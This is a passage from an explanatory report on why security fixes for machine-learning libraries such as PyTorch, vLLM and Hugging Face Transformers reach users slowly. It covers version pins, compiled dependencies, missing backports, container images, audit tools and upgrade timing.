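Ubuntu last updated its page on the 2026 flaw on 28 January 2026, the day after the CVE appeared. The page marks Ubuntu's PyTorch packages as "Needs evaluation" in the two listed releases that include them. Many machine-learning developers install PyTorch from PyPI instead, which may be one reason distributions give these packages low priority.

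Even the newest version doesn't clear every alert. On 4 December 2026, Debian listed 34 unfixed PyTorch CVEs in Debian 13 and 18 in its unstable version. Eight of the 18 are new (CVE-2026-136426 to CVE-2026-136433), and several concern functions that load models. The list also includes CVE-2026-4538, the flaw in `torch.export.load`, which Debian says affects PyTorch 2.14.1, although OSV's record names only 2.10.0.

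### vLLM: a fix that needed another fix

vLLM, the server for language models, shows how one project's fix can depend on another's. On 27 January 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-24357. vLLM had been loading downloaded weights with `torch.load` and leaving weights-only mode off, which was PyTorch's default at the time, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) explains. The developers fixed this by turning the mode on, as PyTorch's documentation recommended.

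But weights-only mode had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which PyTorch fixed two days later in version 2.6.0 and disclosed in April. vLLM required PyTorch 2.5.1, so people who followed its installation instructions got a version in which the new protection didn't work.

Zhou and Song, who had studied the PyTorch flaw, reported this too. OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) reproduces the resulting advisory of 23 April, which lists vLLM 0.8.0 as the first fixed version. For 86 days before that, the public record had listed the vulnerability as patched, although a standard installation with the earlier patch was still open to attack.

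The April advisory has no CVE number of its own and refers to CVE-2025-24357, so a tool that uses only CVE data might report vLLM as fixed after the January patch. It could still find the problem by checking PyTorch separately, as long as it scanned every installed package, not only those the project's developers had listed.

Users could avoid the problem by loading only safetensors files. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-24357* (2025), a copy of the January advisory, notes that this format was not vulnerable and that most models already used it.

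A flaw in Transformers also depends on PyTorch's version. According to GCVE's *Hugging Face Transformers 5.0.0 Release Candidate 1*, CVE-2026-1839 lies in code that resumes an interrupted training run. The code calls `torch.load` without turning on weights-only mode, so it is unsafe with PyTorch versions below 2.6, where the mode is off by default. Someone who can't upgrade Transformers can remove the danger by upgrading PyTorch. vLLM users couldn't upgrade PyTorch separately, because vLLM required one exact version of it.

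### Pins and version limits

Developers pin packages to specific versions so that a working program will still work next month. Pinning also gives everyone who installs the program the same versions, which helps scientists reproduce one another's results. However, a pin keeps a vulnerable version in place even after the vulnerability becomes public, so someone has to notice the problem, change the version number and test the program again.

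*Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), a review of research on outdated dependencies, gives three main reasons why developers put off updating. They fear that a new version will break something, testing takes a lot of work, and they have little influence over packages that other people maintain. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found outdated pins in over 60% of the projects that use popular Java libraries. Of the possible upgrades to a newer minor or patch version, 10% would have removed known vulnerabilities. Python projects may behave differently, but they face the same choice between stability and new fixes.

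It is reasonable to fear that an upgrade will break existing code. Hugging Face released Transformers 5.21.1 on 29 October 2026, three days after 5.21.0, to fix a change that had stopped vLLM from loading models that include their own code. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the developers' apology, "sorry everyone!" The notes for 5.21.0 also list several breaking changes, although a minor version number usually suggests that existing programs will keep working.

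A version range can block a fix as effectively as a pin. vLLM's plugin for Gaudi, Intel's AI processors, used to require Transformers 4.56.0 or later but below 5. Every release in that range contained CVE-2026-4372, so the plugin allowed no fixed version until the developers removed the upper limit, as recorded in vLLM's *release notes v0.19.1*.

### Packages compiled for one version of PyTorch

vLLM requires an exact version of PyTorch because parts of vLLM are compiled. Ordinary Python code looks up functions by name while it runs, so it often works with several versions of a library. Compiled C++ code instead relies on details such as how PyTorch arranges a tensor in memory. If a new version changes the arrangement, the old compiled code may read the wrong memory or fail to load.

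In the vLLM forum thread *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a user asked whether they could ignore the requirement for PyTorch 2.9.0. They were told that even 2.9.1 could cause errors, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee that code compiled for one version will work with the next. vLLM's GPU code also depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on graphics cards. A newer CUDA version may need a newer driver, which only an administrator can install on a shared cluster.

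A PyTorch fix reaches vLLM users in stages. PyTorch releases it, vLLM's developers build and test their code against that version, and users then upgrade vLLM, which may bring many other changes at the same time. For example, vLLM 0.20.0 moved to PyTorch 2.11, a breaking change according to its release notes, and also added support for Transformers 5.

### Transformers 5 and the missing backport

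A backport is a fix that developers add to an older version for people who can't move to the newest one. Hugging Face does not appear to have made one for CVE-2026-4372. Its *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) lists 14 releases from 5.3.0 onwards by 20 May 2026, but none for version 4 after 4.57.6 on 16 January. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) still listed 5.3.0 as the only fixed version.

Version 5.0.0 had come out only 37 days before the fix. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* describe it as the first major release in five years, with 1,200 changes since the previous release, some incompatible with older code. Teams that had planned to wait a few months before migrating now had a security reason to migrate immediately, but they were not told about it until May.

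vLLM's developers were still working on the migration three weeks after the fix. They opened a public list of obstacles, vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), on 27 March. It came to include 14 types of model that vLLM's tests could run only with a Transformers version older than 5.3.0. Many of these models come with Python code from their own publishers that relies on features version 5 removed, and the developers warn that some publishers never update such code.

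People who use those models have usually already set `trust_remote_code` to True, so a flaw that bypasses the setting adds little danger for them. But the same installation may also load other models, and the flaw matters in that case.

Some teams need both old and new versions of a library. The *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, a program for training models that handle text and images, requires Transformers 5.3.0 or later for Qwen3.5 but a version below 5 for LLaVA-OneVision1.5. A team that trains both models needs two separate environments, and only one of them can have the fix.

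Conflicts can also come from a shared dependency. Transformers 5.9.0 needs version 1.5.0 or later of `huggingface-hub`, a small package that downloads files, so it can't be installed alongside a package that requires an older version. A bug report from Red Hat describes a similar conflict in a set of machine-learning packages. One of them needed `huggingface-hub` 1.1.4 or later, and the installation failed because no single version satisfied them all.

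A backport would probably have taken little work, because half of the fix is a single condition that makes the library ignore two field names in `config.json`, and the code it changes is old. Hugging Face could reasonably answer that each extra version line needs its own testing, and that it already publishes a release almost every week. But the last version 4 release was less than two months old when the fix came out, and three of the 4.57 releases were among the six most downloaded Transformers versions ever.

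Users stuck on 4.57 could uninstall the `kernels` package or, if their other packages allowed it, go back to 4.55.4, the last release before the flaw.

### Saved models, container images and copied code

Old model files can delay an upgrade even when no other package blocks it. Since version 2.6.0, PyTorch by default does not load checkpoints that contain a whole model object, so a project with such files has to convert them or turn the protection off. A team that discovers this during an urgent upgrade may go back to 2.5.1.

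scikit-learn models cause more trouble. A pickle stores the names of scikit-learn's classes and the values of their internal attributes, and a new release may rename or reorganise either. scikit-learn's developers don't support loading a model with a different version from the one that saved it. The file may fail to load or, worse, load and give different predictions. Upgrading can therefore mean training every model again, which requires the original data and code.

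Container images keep their own copies of libraries, so upgrading a library on the host machine doesn't change them. Someone has to rebuild and redeploy each image. Companies that supply images also have to decide how long to maintain old versions. Chainguard, one such company, had packages of PyTorch 2.3 for Python 3.11 and Python 3.10. Its engineers added the fix from PyTorch 2.6.0 to the Python 3.11 package and tested it, according to Chainguard's *CGA-hr9f-q6p3-wwhc*. For the Python 3.10 package, *CGA-9727-94h3-h9gg* lists the status "Fix not planned", because PyTorch's developers no longer maintain version 2.3.

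Copied code is the hardest to update because the developers who copied it have to learn of the flaw and fix their own version. For example, SGLang took its vulnerable message-handling file from vLLM, so a new vLLM release could not fix SGLang's copy.

### Three projects and one PyTorch

A hypothetical example shows how these causes combine. In late April 2025, just after CVE-2025-32434 became public, a laboratory has three projects on one server. The projects share a Python environment with PyTorch 2.5.1, which is vulnerable, and the fix is in 2.6.0.

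| Project | What it needs | Can it use 2.6.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | `torch>=2.4`, and checkpoints that hold only tensors | Yes, today |
| Speech recognition | `torch==2.5.1`, and three old checkpoints that hold whole model objects | Yes, after converting the checkpoints |
| Text generation | `fastlayer` 1.4, a compiled package that requires `torch==2.5.1` | Not until someone builds `fastlayer` for 2.6.0 |

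Only 2.5.1 meets all three requirements, so the shared environment can't move to another version. The laboratory should first give each project its own environment. The image-search team can then install 2.6.0, run its tests and finish the same day.

The speech team set its own version pin and can change it. Its checkpoints would fail to load under the new default, but the laboratory made those files and has reason to trust them. The team can load each one a last time with 2.5.1, save only the weights, and then upgrade.

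The text-generation team can't do this. If it forced the installer to accept 2.6.0, `fastlayer` might crash or give wrong results. Turning on weights-only mode in 2.5.1 wouldn't help either, because the flaw is in that mode. But the team can switch to safetensors files, which it can load without calling `torch.load`.

If a model exists only as a pickle, the team can convert it in a separate container with PyTorch 2.6.0 and no passwords or network access. The team loads the file there in weights-only mode, saves the weights as safetensors and copies only the new file to its own environment. This adds a step for every model, and files that need functions outside PyTorch's allow-list won't convert without extra work. If the source code of `fastlayer` is public, the team could also try to compile its own build for PyTorch 2.6.0.

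In January 2026 the laboratory would have to start upgrading again, because PyTorch fixed the memory flaw in weights-only mode in version 2.10.0. All three projects and the conversion container would need that version.

### What audit tools would have found

pip-audit is a free program that compares the Python packages on a machine with a database of known vulnerabilities. In the laboratory it would have reported PyTorch 2.5.1 in all three projects once the Python database had its record in April 2025. It would have done the same for a vLLM user with the January patch, and so pointed to the real problem. It couldn't have warned anyone during the 79 days between PyTorch's fix and the advisory. For CVE-2026-24747, where GitHub's advisory named the wrong package, it might have stayed silent for months.

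Dependabot can also propose the change that installs a fixed version. It couldn't warn about CVE-2026-4372 when the CVE first appeared, because GitHub's staff had not yet reviewed the advisory. The April advisory was filed under vLLM's own name, so Dependabot can use it to warn the many projects that list `vllm` in their requirements but not PyTorch.

Dependabot also proposes ordinary upgrades, without waiting for an advisory. Such a proposal could have brought a project to Transformers 5.3.0 in March, more than two months before the CVE. But automatic upgrades had also carried projects into the vulnerable range, because upgrade tools can't avoid a flaw that nobody has reported yet. SemanticDiff's *Update(deps): Bump transformers from 4.55.2 to 4.57.3* shows one such upgrade for PyTorch's own benchmark code. A page on CodSpeed shows that Renovate, a similar tool, proposed moving another project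 from 4.49.0 to 4.57.6. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects Dependabot's proposals, lists one that raised a project's upper limit to 4.56.0, the first vulnerable release.

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including transitive dependencies, and often a checksum for each. A scanner can use it to check those versions for known vulnerabilities, whereas a requirement like `transformers>=4.28` doesn't show which version a machine has. A lock file also keeps a project on old versions, so fixes take even longer to arrive if nobody updates it.

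A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the contents of a finished product such as a container image. After the CVE for Transformers came out, a company with inventories could have searched them for images containing both a vulnerable version and the `kernels` package. Without inventories, the company would have had to open each image. An inventory would not have revealed SGLang's copy of vLLM's code, because inventories list packages and not the origin of individual files.

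Reachability analysis aims to reduce alerts by checking whether a project can call the vulnerable function. It would have helped a project that installs PyTorch but never loads a saved model. It would have been harder to apply to CVE-2026-4372, because the path from `from_pretrained` to the harmful package depended on a value in a downloaded file. A tool that examines only the source code can't determine that value. It also can't determine whether a call to `torch.load` opens the laboratory's own files or a stranger's.

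### False alarms

All of these tools depend on accurate version data. The affected range in the record for CVE-2026-4372 is too wide, and OSV's copy adds a list of affected release tags from the source repository. That list includes releases as old as 0.1.2 but omits 4.57.6 and 5.2.0. A tool that used the list instead of the range would warn people who were safe and fail to warn people at risk.

Chainguard has two packages of PyTorch 2.3, only one of which has the fix. As with AlmaLinux's patched NumPy, the version number alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Scanners can identify the fixed package if they read the status Chainguard publishes for each one.

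The number of alerts can be a problem even if each is technically correct. One of the unfixed PyTorch CVEs in Debian 13 is for an operation that "produces incorrect output" in some cases. That is a serious bug for a scientist, but few attackers could use it. An administrator with 34 open alerts has to pick out the few that let a model file run code, and severity scores may not help much because databases score the same flaw so differently.

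No single tool covers all these cases. For a small team, a lock file and a daily run of pip-audit would have caught the most cases for the least work. The team would still have needed to read release notes during the months when a fix existed without an advisory.

### How soon to upgrade

Upgrading as soon as a release appears also carries a risk, because attackers sometimes take over a package and publish a malicious version. In December 2024, attackers added cryptocurrency-mining software to releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. PyPI removed the first malicious releases within a day, so people who upgraded immediately were the most likely victims.

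Pinning a project's own dependencies gives less protection against unexpected version changes than it seems to. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) compared npm packages that pinned their dependencies with similar ones that did not. Both groups averaged about 430 dependencies whose versions could still change, mostly transitive ones whose requirements other developers had set. The packages with pins had more outdated dependencies (8.8 on average, compared with 6.0) and more vulnerable ones (2.7 compared with 2.1). A lock file protects a finished application better because it also pins the transitive dependencies.

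A legitimate release can also introduce a vulnerability. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off a check on sparse tensors by default, which let a malicious request corrupt memory in vLLM, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). vLLM fixed this in version 0.11.1, but that version also raised the minimum Transformers version to 4.56.0, according to a request in Red Hat's issue tracker. Anyone who upgraded vLLM to remove the memory flaw therefore had to install a Transformers release with CVE-2026-4372. Upgrading was still the right choice, because attackers could read about the memory flaw in November 2025, and Pluto Security didn't report the Transformers flaw until the following February.

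A short wait is a sensible compromise for ordinary upgrades. Dependabot has a cooldown setting that delays them for a chosen number of days but lets security updates through immediately. A one-week wait would have avoided both the malicious Ultralytics releases and the Transformers change that broke vLLM for three days.

A rule that makes projects wait before installing new releases also delays silent security fixes, because they look like ordinary upgrades. The delay would have mattered little for Transformers 5.3.0, since a project with a seven-day wait could have installed it on 11 March, 74 days before the CVE appeared. Projects that upgraded only in response to alerts stayed exposed for far longer.
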